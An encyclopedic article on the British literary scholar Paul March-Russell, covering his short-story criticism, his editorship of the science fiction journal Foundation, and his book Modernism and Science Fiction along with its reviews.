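# Paul March-Russell: science fiction scholar and editor of Foundation

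## University teaching and the study of the short story

Paul March-Russell is a British literary scholar who writes on the short story, modernism and science fiction. He taught comparative literature at the University of Kent for more than a decade, and in 2013 he became editor of the academic journal *Foundation: The International Review of Science Fiction*. He wrote the textbook *The Short Story: An Introduction*, and has also published essays on robots, machine intelligence and AI-made music.

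Four terms from literary history recur in March-Russell's work. Modernism is the experimental literature and art of roughly the 1880s to the 1940s, which broke with inherited forms in response to modern life. Scientific romance is British speculative fiction of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, such as H. G. Wells's early novels, written before "science fiction" became the usual name. Pulp science fiction filled the cheap American magazines that followed *Amazing Stories* (1926). The New Wave was the experimental science fiction of the 1960s and 1970s, centred on the British magazine *New Worlds* and the writer J. G. Ballard. March-Russell discussed modernism alongside all three kinds of science fiction in a book that Kent announced in *Paul March-Russell publishes on modernism in sci-fi* (2015), but he came to the subject through the short story.

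### Education and posts

March-Russell took his doctorate at Kent in 1998 with a thesis on *Early modernism and the English short story, 1890-1920*, supervised by David Ayers. (The title page has his surname without the hyphen.) In the acknowledgements he mentions his 1994 Kent MA thesis on Katherine Mansfield and thanks two teachers at Oxford Brookes University, Roger Griffin for introducing him to the history of the *fin de siècle* and Nigel Messenger for first interesting him in the short story. He therefore probably took his first degree at Oxford Brookes, though he does not mention one.

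According to his own author profile, *Paul March-Russell*, on The Conversation, a news site for academics, March-Russell was a Specialist Associate Lecturer in Comparative Literature at Kent from 2007, and also Director of Part-Time Studies between 2008 and 2015. Edinburgh University Press, however, called him an Honorary Lecturer in its author note for *The Short Story: An Introduction* (2009). Kent still called him a Specialist Associate Lecturer on 16 October 2017, in *Paul March-Russell on ecocriticism*, but called him a Lecturer on 19 October 2018, in *Paul March-Russell contributes chapter to edited collection*, and again on 19 May 2020, in *Paul March-Russell on urban fantasy*. His Kent post ended some time after that, and he later joined the staff of Cardiff Metropolitan University, where he had earlier been an external examiner. His staff page there lists publications up to 2022.

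He won a teaching prize from Kent's Faculty of Humanities in 2008 and a certificate for student support ten years later. He co-supervised a doctorate on imaginary architecture in the work of Mervyn Peake, author of the Gormenghast novels. The thesis appears to be Imogen Lesser Woods's, from 2018, which the Kent Academic Repository lists on his page. When he wrote the profile, he was co-supervising two more doctorates, one on mesmerism from Ada Lovelace to Arthur Conan Doyle and one on dystopia and the body.

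### The quarrel with Poe

March-Russell's doctoral thesis begins by complaining that critics were still repeating the preferences of Edgar Allan Poe and Brander Matthews as if they were facts about the short story, a century after Matthews wrote. Reviewing Nathaniel Hawthorne's *Twice-Told Tales* in 1842, Poe held that a tale should aim at a single effect. The writer should settle on the design beforehand, use no word that does not serve it, and keep the tale short enough to read in one sitting of between half an hour and two hours. From 1884 Matthews, an American critic, turned this into a doctrine. He wrote "Short-story" with a capital and a hyphen to distinguish the work of art, with its symmetry of design, from a story that merely happened to be short.

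Following the critic Ian Reid, March-Russell objected that economy, symmetry and a turning point are features of Poe's own stories, with their puzzles and entrapments, and that plenty of good short stories lack them. He also argued that Poe's "effect" does not distinguish the short story from other forms. It works by disturbing readers and holding back the explanation so that they read on, and the popular sensation novels of mid-Victorian Britain did much the same at far greater length. He thought, too, that Poe had made writing a means to an end and reading a kind of consumption. On this view, the commercial handbooks of the 1890s, which taught story-writing as the application of formulas, followed naturally from Poe's approach.

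In his thesis, March-Russell traced the taste for symmetrical design in short stories to late-Victorian vitalism, the view that living things have a quality that no mechanism can have. Critics who feared that their culture was degenerating wanted wholeness and purity, which they associated with an image of rural England. A well-proportioned story looked whole to them in the way that an organism is whole. The England of 1890 to 1920, however, was urban and technocratic. March-Russell argued that the early modernists took up the short story because it could leave things out and stay ambiguous, and that they let the reader see that it had been manufactured. He added that by questioning symmetry they exposed how much of the old longing for organic wholeness they still had.

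His first example is a 1938 parody of the modern short story by the *Punch* satirist Pont, in which a woman's thoughts drift around a lumber room and she mistakes an old fur coat for palms. March Russell argued that Pont treats the short story as feminine, self-absorbed and mechanical, in contrast to the novel, which readers supposed to be masculine, outward-looking and organic. One parody is weak evidence, and this one dates from eighteen years after the period of the thesis, but it shows how closely a hostile reader could identify the short story with modernism. The main evidence is in the chapters on Guy de Maupassant, Henry James, George Egerton and Vernon Lee, Joseph Conrad and Rudyard Kipling, D. H. Lawrence, and Mansfield.

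March-Russell adopted the critic Norman Friedman's minimal definition of the short story, "a short narrative fiction in prose", instead of offering his own. He reasoned that any fuller definition would exclude some period or subgenre.

### *The Short Story: An Introduction*

The 2009 textbook is much wider in scope than the thesis. March-Russell arranged its twenty short chapters more by theme than by date, with subjects including riddles and hoaxes, the well-made story, the anthology, the story cycle, the city, ghost stories, minimalism and the postcolonial story. The first chapter is "Origins: From Folktale to Art-Tale". He uses "art-tale" to mean a deliberate literary composition that bridges the gap between the folk tale and the modern short story. In the 1998 thesis, he had approved of the critic Walter Allen for starting the modern story in English with Sir Walter Scott, because that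 choice separated written stories from spoken ones. In the textbook, he instead traces the short story back to earlier forms, including parables, fables and creation myths.

The publisher presented March-Russell's book as an account of the short story's economics as well as its history and aesthetics, and whole chapters deal with the anthology, the short story in England and the form's place in universities. Roy Johnson, who reviewed the book for Mantex (*wide-ranging survey of story types and subjects*, 2009), counted among its strengths the treatment of the form's commercial decline, the creative writing courses that support its reputation, and the little magazines (literary periodicals with small circulations) that have kept it alive. In 2011, when the BBC planned to broadcast fewer short stories on Radio 4, March-Russell discussed the cuts in an essay for Thresholds, a short story forum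 at the University of Chichester.

Johnson thought the chapter on Poe was one of the best in the book and noted with interest that March-Russell was willing to defend O. Henry, the American master of the surprise ending, whom critics tend to look down on. He criticized the book's method, saying that it covered too many writers too briefly, jumbled periods together, and in some later chapters drew on novels and novellas as much as on stories. He also found no general conclusion, which matches the contents list, where the bibliography directly follows the chapter on postcolonial stories.

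Two of Johnson's other remarks are less convincing. He thought it a mistake to treat the novella as merely a long story, but that depends on how one defines the short story. If it is only a short prose narrative, it differs from a novella only in length. Drawing a firmer line requires a theory of the story's proper shape, which March-Russell had been arguing against since 1998. Johnson also suspected that the book was a reworked PhD thesis. The attack on Poe does go back to the thesis, but the thesis had six chapters on three decades of mostly English writing, and most of the textbook's subjects lie outside it.

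A student reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Student Review* (2009) liked the book more than Johnson did, finding it accessible, well organised and infectiously enthusiastic. The reviewer took from it an explanation of why universities neglect the short story. Short stories ought to suit a crowded syllabus, but because they are brief, they often leave their own questions open, which frustrates students who have learned to hunt for a text's meaning. The two verdicts are compatible, since Johnson wanted a sustained argument and the student wanted an introduction.

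### Ballard and the story cycle

A short story cycle is a book of stories that can be read separately but mean more together, according to the description of *The American Short Story Cycle*, a history of the genre. Cycles are hard to explain with Poe's theory. Each story may have its single effect, but whatever the book adds comes from the links between stories, which a rule about reading in one sitting doesn't explain. March-Russell devoted a chapter to the cycle in 2009. Two years later he applied the idea to science fiction in an essay called "Exploding the Open Book". The subtitle listed in the Kent Academic Repository names *The Atrocity Exhibition* and *Vermilion Sands* and refers to the ethics of the story cycle.

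Both books are by Ballard. *Vermilion Sands* (1971) is a familiar kind of cycle, in which the stories share a decaying desert resort but have different characters, and each has a beginning and an end. *The Atrocity Exhibition* (1970) is much more loosely connected. Its chapters are divided into short paragraphs with their own headings, and the central figure's name keeps changing. There is so little plot that many of the paragraphs can be read out of order. Its recurring obsessions include car crashes, the Kennedy assassination and the bodies of film stars. If both books are cycles, then a cycle needs neither a common setting nor a stable character.

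The word "ethics" in the subtitle also clearly applies. Ballard sets atrocity beside celebrity in flat, clinical prose, without passing judgement. Readers must make the connections themselves, and so take on some responsibility for them. A single well-made story, with its effect worked out in advance, leaves less of this to the reader.

March-Russell starts from a problem in short story theory and tests it on a writer better known to science fiction critics. A second essay, "The Writing Machine" (2012), places Ballard within modern and postmodern short story theory, and its title recalls the mechanical quality that Pont had mocked in 1938. In a 2016 chapter, March-Russell discussed the "colonial imaginary" of Ballard, Jules Verne and the French experimental writers Raymond Roussel and Alfred Jarry.

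### The edited volumes

March-Russell also edited May Sinclair's *Uncanny Stories* (2006) and *The Wheel of God* (2011), a novel by George Egerton, one of the writers in his thesis. With Carmen Casaliggi he edited *Ruskin in Perspective* (2007) and *Legacies of Romanticism* (2012), a collection on Romanticism's later influence in literature and culture. His chapter in the second book is "The Neo-Romantic Wyndham Lewis". The title challenges the usual view of Lewis, a painter and novelist, as a hard, anti-Romantic modernist. It also fits March-Russell's thesis, in which modernists hold on to more of the past than they admit.

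The introduction to *The Postcolonial Short Story* (2013), which March-Russell edited with Maggie Awadalla, opens with Walter Benjamin's essay "The Storyteller" (1936). Awadalla and March-Russell quote Benjamin's claim that the short story "has removed itself from oral tradition", a loss he mourned and thought inevitable. They reply that he treated a European history as universal. Economic development was far more uneven in former colonies, and oral and performance cultures survived there, so North African and Afro-Caribbean writers could draw on them. They make a similar criticism of Frank O'Connor's *The Lonely Voice* (1963), where he argues that short stories thrive in unsettled societies because they give submerged populations a hearing. They find his idea of a community too simple, because migration and differences of language complicate it.

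Awadalla and March-Russell base their own theory on the critic Adrian Hunter's suggestion that the short story might be read as "minor literature". The French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari used the phrase for what a minority writes in a major language. They argued that colonisation distorts the language, and that because the minority has so little room to speak, everything it writes is immediately political and each individual utterance takes on a collective value. Awadalla and March-Russell see a likeness to the short story, which belongs to neither high nor low culture and has always been overshadowed by the novel.

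The likeness between the short story and minor literature is suggestive but limited. A form can be marginal in the book trade even when its writers are not, as Kipling's career shows. The editors themselves call minor literature one framework among several, and it can't support a much stronger claim than that.

Awadalla and March-Russell draw their firmer evidence from magazines. *Okike*, which Chinua Achebe founded after the Biafran War to sustain Igbo culture, was to some extent an elite publication. The South African *Drum* was a general-interest magazine that also printed fiction, and *Staffrider*, in the 1970s and 1980s, had a popular base too. All three published short stories, and the two scholars trace the form's political potential to its having both elite and popular readers. They add that the subject needs a detailed study of magazine culture, which their own volume could not provide.

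## Editing Foundation, SF Storyworlds and Gold SF

March-Russell became editor of *Foundation* in 2013, the year *The Postcolonial Short Story* came out. The journal is peer-reviewed, but many of its readers have always been fans and novelists. It began in March 1972 and is the second oldest academic journal devoted to science fiction. The Science Fiction Foundation, a British charity, published three issues a year until 2025, when it cut the number to two, in spring and autumn.

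### Fans, writers and academics

British universities taught very little science fiction when the journal started, so the journal had few academics to draw on. According to the *Foundation* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, professional novelists wrote much of the early criticism. They passed judgement more readily than their American colleagues and were keener to establish a canon of important works. The American scholar Gary K. Wolfe saw "certain traditions of fan scholarship" in their work, and did not mean this wholly as a criticism. The tone became more academic under Edward James, Farah Mendlesohn and Graham Sleight, who between them ran the journal from 1986 to 2013.

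March-Russell recounted the history of the journal's parent body in *The Science Fiction Foundation at Fifty* (2021). George Hay, a writer and self-styled "futures consultant", conceived it in October 1970 as a think tank that would re-educate the planet with the values of science fiction. Charles Barren, who became its first chair and the journal's first editor, only wanted writers and critics to take the genre seriously as literature. North East London Polytechnic gave the two men a base in 1971. Barren hoped, far too optimistically, to sell up to 5,000 copies of the journal through high-street shops. In 1974 the administrator, Peter Nicholls, took over as editor in what March-Russell describes as more or less a coup, and dropped nearly all the fiction and poetry. Hay and Barren thought the academics had won. Nicholls disagreed, and later said that *Foundation* couldn't be an academic journal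 because there was no academic infrastructure to support it.

Since 1972, the charity's stated aims have been to provide research facilities, promote science fiction in education, spread information about it and encourage a discriminating understanding of it. March-Russell calls the charity "para-academic", meaning that full-time academics, postgraduates, unaffiliated scholars and fans all do research there at the edge of the university system. In 2021, when British universities were cutting jobs and closing departments, he expected the number of independent scholars to grow. He argued that the charity could support them because it did not depend on any one department, its membership cost between £15 and £50 a year, and the journal had repeatedly turned away from large commercial publishers such as Elsevier.

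His own history of the organisation shows the limits of that shelter. Its greatest asset, a research library that now holds more than 40,000 items, has always needed a university to house it. When the polytechnic became the University of East London in 1991, it withdrew its remaining support from the library and the journal, and the books had to move to Liverpool. March-Russell admits that the charity has no office or building. It also has little money to give away. The travel fund it launched for independent scholars in 2023 pays up to £500. A scholar who has lost a job can find readers and colleagues there but can't make a living from it. By early 2026 March-Russell was in a similar position himself, as the Science Fiction Foundation described him as a former senior lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University and mentioned no current university post.

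He also thought that the organisation would eventually have to merge with the networks that younger researchers had set up alongside it. The journal has moved somewhat in that direction, as its present book reviews editor, Jonathan Thornton, also helps to organise one of those networks' conferences, Current Research in Speculative Fiction, at Liverpool.

### The first issue

The University of Kent announced March-Russell's appointment in May 2013, in *Science-fiction journal lands in SECL*. He said that *Foundation* had a tradition of representing science fiction from around the world as well as from Britain. London was to host the World Science Fiction Convention in 2014, and he wanted the journal to be at the forefront of the celebrations. These aims were modest, as one would expect in a university news item, and the issues he edited are a better guide to what he wanted.

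March-Russell's first issue was number 116. Kent reported in *Paul March-Russell's first issue of Foundation* that he opened it with a *Doctor Who* joke, saying that Matt Smith had regenerated into Peter Capaldi and Graham Sleight had regenerated into him. The rest of the issue was largely a tribute to the Scottish novelist Iain Banks, who had died in 2013. Banks wrote realist novels under that name and science fiction as Iain M. Banks, so he suited an editor who had come to the genre from mainstream literature. Paul Kincaid wrote on Banks's early fiction, Joe Norman on his atheism and humanism, and Robert Duggan on his "outside context problems" (threats so foreign to a society that it cannot foresee them). Andrew J. Wilson contributed conversations with Banks.

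### An issue from 2020

The Science Fiction Foundation's *Foundation 137* (2020) gives a good idea of the editor's job. Authors sent articles of about 6,000 words directly to March-Russell, while publishers sent books to a separate reviews editor, Allen Stroud. The journal had an editorial team of five. The year's three issues cost £25 for a British reader and £50 for a university.

March-Russell wrote the editorial during the second wave of Covid-19. He began with the poet Frank O'Hara's line that in times of crisis "we must all decide again and again whom we love", and asked how readers of science fiction could do so when they no longer agreed on the genre's history. He said the accepted history was largely the work of two or three editors, above all Hugo Gernsback, who founded *Amazing Stories*, and John W. Campbell of *Astounding Science Fiction*. Archives, he argued, show that other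 paths were open at the time, even within North America, that women were writing and editing, and that the consensus came afterwards. He therefore wanted readers to go back to the sources and argue about what they found. Doing so would exercise the skills that democracy requires: exploring independently, listening to others and reaching a reasoned decision.

The historical half of this argument is stronger than the political half. An archive can show that a magazine published women whom later historians left out, and that matters with or without a theory of democracy. The political half depends on an analogy between voters and readers, but voters have to live with a common result, while two readers who disagree about Campbell can go on disagreeing. March-Russell partly concedes this when he says that deciding not to decide is also an act of agency.

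March-Russell's main example was the contrast between the Hugo Awards and the Retro-Hugos, both voted on by fans. The Hugos go to recent work and reflect how diverse the field has become, while the Retro-Hugos go to work from years that had no Hugos and tend to confirm the old canon. He saw in this contrast a lack of dialogue between younger and older fans. The comparison doesn't clearly separate the two groups, though, because members of present-day conventions vote for both awards.

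The issue has five main articles. In the first, Jonathan Hay challenges Darko Suvin, whose 1979 book *Metamorphoses of Science Fiction* has shaped the academic study of the genre ever since. Suvin held that a science fiction story depends on a "novum", a new thing such as an invention or an alien society, which makes the reader's own world look strange. Hay replies that every novum loses its newness, both within a story as readers come to understand it and across the genre as other writers reuse it. He calls this "novum decay" and concludes that the ordinary, even boring parts of a story matter as much as the inventions, because readers make sense of the inventions through them. His test case is Duncan Jones's film *Source Code* (2011), which opens with a long aerial view of a Chicago that could belong to any realist film.

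Hay also cites brain-imaging research, which found that people process a metaphor in less sensory detail as it becomes familiar. This supports the general idea that novelty wears off, but the researchers tested metaphors in sentences, and Hay extends their finding to time machines in novels. The novelist and critic Joanna Russ provides better support for the claim that ideas wear out across the genre, as she had already described how science fiction uses up its material.

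The other four articles focus more on particular books and programmes. Andrew Milner looks for utopia in three recent climate novels, and Jo Lindsay Walton examines money in Cory Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*. Joe Street interprets Philip K. Dick's bounty hunters in terms of race, and Aris Mousoutzanis writes about the androids in the British television series *Humans*. March-Russell noted in the editorial that the two android articles appeared in the centenary year of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot".

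After the articles come the parts that a purely academic journal would probably leave out. The German novelist Andreas Eschbach writes about *Perry Rhodan*, a German space adventure series, for the regular feature "The Fourfold Library". Sonja Fritzsche, Paul Kincaid and Adam Roberts discuss who gets to write the genre's history. There are also two conference reports and seven book reviews, covering four scholarly books and three novels. The charity regards reviewing both fiction and non-fiction as unique to *Foundation*.

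Under the Science Fiction Foundation's later *Notes for Contributors/Style Guide*, articles may run from 5,000 to 8,000 words and should be in "clear, plain English". Authors should explain their theoretical terms and avoid jargon. A review should run to about 1,500 words, outline the book and weigh its strengths and weaknesses, without becoming a "mini-essay" or a platform for the reviewer's unsupported opinions. Hay's article, with its reference to the novum's "intratextual instability", would have fallen short of the plain English standard in places. Some of this language is unavoidable in a journal for both fans and academics, because the academics need to publish in the language of their profession.

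March-Russell kept returning to the question of who belongs in the history of science fiction. The 2020 editorial announced an issue on "decolonising sf" for the following summer. *Foundation 151* (2025) has a special section of six essays on women in the Black fantastic, covering writers such as Octavia Butler, N. K. Jemisin and Nnedi Okorafor. It also includes a piece by the Liverpool curator, Tom Dillon, on decolonising the library's collections. March-Russell contributed an editorial, an interview and a book review. The novelist Gwyneth Jones reviewed his study of Ballard's *Crash* in the issue, which is a little awkward for a journal he edits, though it helps that someone else runs the book reviews.

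### The two departures

In September 2019, the trade magazine Locus reported in *Foundation Call for New Editor* that March-Russell was stepping down and that candidates should send a CV and their plans for the journal to Graham Sleight by the end of the month. But March-Russell was still editor in 2020 and stayed for another six years. The search may have failed, or he may have changed his mind.

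The second search succeeded. A former reviews editor of the journal *Fafnir* writes on the blog Stratofanatic (2026) that news of March-Russell's departure came in spring 2025 and that their own application for the post was unsuccessful. On 8 January 2026 the charity announced Nick Hubble's appointment in *Prof Nick Hubble to Be Foundation's New Editor*. It said that Hubble's first issue would appear in the autumn and that March-Russell would co-edit it. That issue, number 153, is therefore probably March-Russell's last. Consistent with this timetable, the charity still called him the current editor when it invited articles for the issue in *CfP: 100 Years of Wonder*, and by October the online magazine Strange Horizons was calling him the outgoing editor.

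From number 116 to number 153 is 38 issues. Only Edward James, with 47, has edited more.

Number 153 marks the centenary of *Amazing Stories*, and the call for articles takes up the argument of the 2020 editorial. Critics from Brian Aldiss to Jeff VanderMeer have played down pulp science fiction, while Gary Westfahl has defended Gernsback and Campbell as essential to understanding the genre. More recently, the writer Jeannette Ng denounced Campbell's racism. The call invites articles on what can still be said for the pulps, and on editors other than Gernsback and Campbell, Black and Latin American pulp fiction, women writers and readers, copyright, and distribution. The original deadline was 5 April 2026. The charity later moved it to 4 May and offered extensions of up to three months, which left little time before an autumn publication.

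Hubble is an honorary professor of English at Brunel University London. Their interests are close to March-Russell's, so readers of *Foundation* can probably expect continuity. They co-edited a book on Banks's science fiction, judged the Arthur C. Clarke Award, and wrote an essay for *Modernism/modernity* on modernism as science fiction. They first appeared in *Foundation* in 2005 and reviewed Tamsyn Muir's novel *Gideon the Ninth* for the 2020 issue.

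### Two book series

March-Russell was also general editor of SF Storyworlds, a book series from the small academic publisher Gylphi. He used the title "general editor" in his profile on The Conversation, and Kent used it too. He and the novelist Una McCormack are commissioning editors of Gold SF, which they announced in April 2020 as an imprint of Goldsmiths Press, the publishing house of Goldsmiths, University of London.

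At Gold SF, which publishes new feminist science fiction, March-Russell selects fiction rather than criticism. The first call was for novellas and novels that respond to the present, with suggested subjects such as the alt-right, the climate crisis, refugees, indigenous knowledge and resistance. McCormack and March-Russell especially wanted writers not traditionally represented in science fiction, literary fiction or liberal feminism, which seeks equal rights for women within existing institutions. They wanted the imprint's feminism to be broader, and a later note in Strange Horizons calls it "intersectional", meaning that it considers sex together with race, class and other inequalities.

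The imprint does for new writing roughly what the 2020 editorial recommended for old writing. If a few editors once decided what science fiction was, one remedy is to have different editors look for different books. March-Russell and McCormack set up a board of nine, including themselves, with academics and novelists such as Aliya Whiteley and Sheree Renée Thomas. The board still comes from a small circle. McCormack and another member, C. Palmer-Patel, are also trustees of the Science Fiction Foundation, and Thomas wrote an autobiographical essay for *Foundation* in 2025. An open call is one way to reach writers outside that circle.

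### Judging and reviewing

March-Russell was a juror for the 2017 and 2018 Arthur C. Clarke Awards, as Kent announced in *Paul March-Russell to judge Arthur C Clarke award* (2016). The award, which Clarke funded with a grant, has gone each year since 1987 to the best science fiction novel first published in the United Kingdom during the previous year. A volunteer jury draws up a shortlist of six and picks the winner. Organisations including the Science Fiction Foundation supply the jurors, who serve for two years. In 2021 March-Russell helped to choose the shortlist for the Edge Hill Prize for short story collections.

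March-Russell co-organised "2017: A Clarke Odyssey", a conference at Canterbury Christ Church University marking the centenary of Arthur C. Clarke's birth. In 2022 he and Andrew M. Butler published *Rendezvous with Arthur C. Clarke* with Gylphi, a collection of essays that probably grew out of the conference. The title plays on Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*.

March-Russell also reviews new fiction for *Strange Horizons*. His review of E. J. Swift's novel *When There Are Wolves Again* reached the shortlist for a 2026 British Science Fiction Association award.

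## Modernism and Science Fiction and the criticism that followed

March-Russell published *Modernism and Science Fiction*, his fullest account of the genre, in 2015, two years after he took over *Foundation*. In it he asked how far science fiction, which emerged alongside modernism at the end of the nineteenth century, can be called modernist. He also asked how far the modernists, responding to Darwin, Edison and Einstein, drew on ideas and images that we would now call science fiction. His examples come from literature, film and the visual arts in Britain, Europe and the Americas, and run from Edward Bulwer-Lytton's *The Coming Race* (1871) to J. G. Ballard's *Crash* (1973).

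March-Russell had suspected a connection between modernism and science fiction since he was a student. In an editorial for the British Science Fiction Association's magazine, *Vector 299/Modernisms*, March-Russell (2024) recalled reading James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man* and realising that Alfred Bester had parodied a passage from it in *The Stars My Destination*. He presumably meant the schoolboy rhyme in which Stephen Dedalus gives his name, nation, dwelling place and hope of heaven, since Bester's spaceman has a version that ends with the stars. Children had long written such rhymes in their books, so the resemblance alone doesn't prove that Bester was parodying Joyce, but it made March-Russell doubt the usual view that modernism and mass culture had nothing to do with each other.

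There is also evidence of interest in the other direction. *Modernism and Science Fiction* (Stock, 2022), the introduction to an online forum with the same title as the book, opens with a 1937 letter from Virginia Woolf to Olaf Stapledon, who wrote vast histories of the future. She told him that he was grasping ideas she had tried to express in fiction, and that he had "gone much further". Woolf was thanking a fellow author, so some of this may be politeness, but she was still describing a shared aim, which the usual story does not account for.

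### Griffin's definition

Borrowings like Bester's can help with the second question. The first depends on the definition of modernism, and March-Russell relied on that of Roger Griffin, the historian who had taught him at Oxford Brookes and who edited the series in which the book appeared. Griffin's definition is much wider than experimental art. In his account, modernisation weakens religion and uproots people from settled communities, so they lose their shared values. Modernism is any cultural or social attempt to recover a sense of transcendent meaning after that loss, a search he calls a "nomic quest", from *nomos*, the Greek for law or custom. Other books in the series apply the idea to totalitarianism and the occult.

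March-Russell needed to define modernism as a search for meaning in a secular world so that a plainly written story about a rocket could count as modernist. A definition based on difficult style would exclude most early science fiction. Critics praised Wells for his clear, vigorous prose and held it up as a cure for the decadent art of the *fin de siècle*, and the pulps mostly printed plain adventure stories.

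He also sees science fiction as suspended between the "poles of immanence and transcendence". Transcendence means escaping the limits of the body and the material world, usually through technology, while immanence means finding whatever meaning there is within that world. Science fiction writers are drawn to transcendence but keep doubting it, often because they fear that machines will supplant the people they were meant to free. Stock calls this a Hegelian dialectic, a movement between opposites that never settles on either, and notes that it builds on a comparison with Gnosticism, the ancient religious belief that secret knowledge can free the spirit from matter.

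It is hard to say what falls outside so wide a definition. In 2024 March-Russell complained that the scholars Douglas Mao and Rebecca Walkowitz had stretched modernism until almost anything could count, including all postcolonial writing. One could say much the same of Griffin. March-Russell responded by calling science fiction a "para-modernist practice", one that runs beside the recognised kinds of modernism, resembles them and exchanges ideas with them. This is more cautious than Griffin's definition, under which any science fiction that seeks transcendent meaning is modernist and the "para-" is unnecessary. I suspect that most literary critics will find the cautious version easier to accept, because it lets them keep using "modernism" for Woolf and Joyce.

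### From scientific romance to the New Wave

The first of the book's four chapters covers scientific romance. March-Russell points out that "science" once meant any systematic knowledge, including theology, and took on its narrower secular sense only in the 1870s. He then argues that both writers of scientific romance and the avant-garde gave new technology an erotic appeal, and that they imagined the joining of machines and bodies, often women's bodies, with delight and queasiness. In Auguste Villiers de l'Isle-Adam's *Tomorrow's Eve* (1886), a fictional Thomas Edison builds an android for a lord who loves a singer's beauty but despises her mind. The android has the singer's looks, and phonographs supply nobler conversation. The story contains both of March-Russell's poles, since the lord wants an ideal beyond the flesh and receives an elaborate machine.

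The second chapter moves from personal to political transcendence. Many modernists thought their society was beyond reform and imagined its renewal through collapse or violent overthrow. March-Russell argues that science fiction writers shared this wish but also asked what would come next. He finds the early Wells alternating between excitement at apocalypse and calm visions of utopia. In *A Modern Utopia* (1905), Wells proposed government by a scientific elite. March-Russell sides with the critics who think *Brave New World* (1932) leaves unclear whether Aldous Huxley is recommending something similar.

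Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We* (1921) is the best test of the argument. The narrator, an engineer in a mathematically regulated state, is building a spaceship to carry its order to other worlds. His desire for a rebellious woman upsets his faith in the system. The book looks misogynistic because female sexuality causes the disorder, but March-Russell argues that the state has taught its citizens this misogyny and that they have to unlearn it. This is persuasive because Zamyatin tells the story through the engineer's diary, and readers have good reason to distrust him.

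The pulp chapter begins with the Protestant work ethic, the belief that disciplined labour has moral worth. March-Russell treats it as a way of countering disenchantment, the sense that science and bureaucracy have emptied the world of mystery. Its hero is the engineer, often modelled on the myth of Edison as a lone inventor, who finds purpose in solving problems and doesn't need a church to provide it. On this reading, the stock hero of the pulp magazines is on Griffin's quest as much as any poet. The chapter also compares Soviet writers, who made Mars the place for a break with the past, with Edgar Rice Burroughs, who sent white Americans there to reassert a supposed racial superiority.

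In the last chapter March-Russell argues that the New Wave was less unified than its reputation suggests. Brian Aldiss and Christopher Priest, uneasy about American influence, stressed a British tradition going back to Mary Shelley and Wells, whereas Ballard rejected Wells and was more open to American models. March-Russell also looks for older sources. Blaise Cendrars's novel *Moravagine* (1926), about a murderer who takes up writing science fiction, anticipates the mixture of sex, death and technology in Ballard. Elsewhere he applies the critic Susan Sontag's "aesthetics of silence" to Aldiss's novels of information overload. The pairing makes sense because a reader who receives far too much information may learn as little as one who receives none. A coda traces modernism's influence on William Gibson, Octavia Butler, Kim Stanley Robinson and China Miéville.

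### Rival histories

Others had connected modernism and science fiction before March-Russell, and in the *Vector* editorial he explained what he thought was wrong with their attempts. Fred Pfeil, writing in 1990, argued that the genre turned modernist only briefly, in the New Wave, after the adolescent pleasures of the pulps. Phillip Wegner, in a 2007 article, argued that it alternated between realism and modernism: realist with Wells, modernist with Huxley, Stapledon and Zamyatin, realist again with the pulps, and modernist again from the late 1950s. March-Russell repeats Andrew Milner's objection that Wegner never explains why Wells is a realist and his immediate successors are modernists. He adds that both critics read the genre's history backwards from the 1980s and undervalue the pulps. J. P. Telotte does value the pulps and compares their style with that of cinema, but March-Russell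 says Telotte does so without defining modernism.

His own book does better on these points. It states a definition, and its chapters overlap in time: one covers the utopias of the 1920s and 1930s, and another covers the pulps of the same decades. But the criticism of Wegner is out of date. As Stock reports, Wegner argued in his later *Shockwaves of Possibility* that all science fiction after its beginnings is modernist, "from the most formally daring to most formulaic". This argument includes the pulps as firmly as March-Russell's does, but it is Marxist and does not rely on Griffin.

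### Reviews, and the question of women writers

Fran Bigman, reviewing the book for Strange Horizons in March 2016, called it incisive and readable, and liked how it complicates the division between high art and pulp. She also found the book, which is under two hundred pages long, compressed. She thought the pulp chapter moves too abruptly from a general point about the work ethic to the figure of the engineer, and that the discussion of French androids needed more context and some comparison with books in English. In *SFRA Review*, the journal of the Science Fiction Research Association, Michelle K. Yost observed that the book's four chapters cover a century, "twice the number of years identified as Modernist". She recommended at least some excerpts for class discussion.

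Bigman's more serious complaint was about how March-Russell covered women writers. She wanted him to discuss their books throughout, in relation to any subject they address, instead of under headings such as "feminist dystopias". That heading also leaves out women who wrote against feminism, such as Bridget Chetwynd, whose *Future Imperfect* (1946) depicts women taking power and ruining society.

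The complaint is partly right. Women appear elsewhere in the book. Butler is in the coda, and C. L. Moore is in the pulp chapter, where March-Russell says that her 1944 story about a dancer whose brain survives in a metal body gives a more ambiguous picture of superhuman power than the magazines usually did. But, as Bigman notes, he doesn't say how. The layout hurts the book most in the utopia chapter. One of that chapter's main subjects is rule by scientists, which Rose Macaulay had satirised in *What Not* (1919), where a government ministry regulates marriage according to intelligence. Charlotte Haldane's *Man's World* (1926), in which male scientists govern and decide which women may become mothers, influenced *Brave New World*, according to Bigman. March-Russell compares Haldane with Katherine Burdekin, who wrote *Swastika Night* (1937), and prefers Burdekin because she unsettles fixed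 ideas of the sexes. The chapter could have discussed both Macaulay and Haldane alongside Wells and Huxley without needing gender as a reason to include them.

March-Russell's other work does show an interest in women writers. In 2009 he contributed the essay "Art and Amity" to Farah Mendlesohn's collection *On Joanna Russ*, comparing Russ, the American novelist and critic, with the modernist poet Mina Loy. The essay put a woman at the centre of his main subject, the exchange between modernism and science fiction, six years before his general history of it. He published on Russ again in 2015, the same year as the book. This work only partly answers Bigman, because Russ, who wrote *The Female Man*, is one of the genre's most famous feminists, and a critic who chooses her is still turning to women's science fiction where feminism is the obvious topic.

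The *Vector* issue that March-Russell guest-edited in 2024 comes closer to what Bigman asked for. In it, Nina Allan writes about Kay Dick, Anna Kavan and Ann Quin as well as Ballard, and Angela Acosta discusses utopia and dystopia in stories by two Spanish women, Ángeles Vicente and Halma Angélico.

### Scholars of modernism, and the wider world

Scholars of modernism have used the book mainly as a starting point. Stock, writing for *Modernism/modernity*, presents March-Russell and Wegner as offering two ways of relating the fields, then discusses what he thinks both fields have neglected, especially empire and race. His main example is "The Comet" (1920) by the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois. Poisonous gas from a comet appears to kill everyone in New York except Jim, a Black bank messenger, and Julia, a rich white woman. For a few hours Jim can move about the city freely, but the old racial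 restrictions return when Julia's father and fiancé turn up alive.

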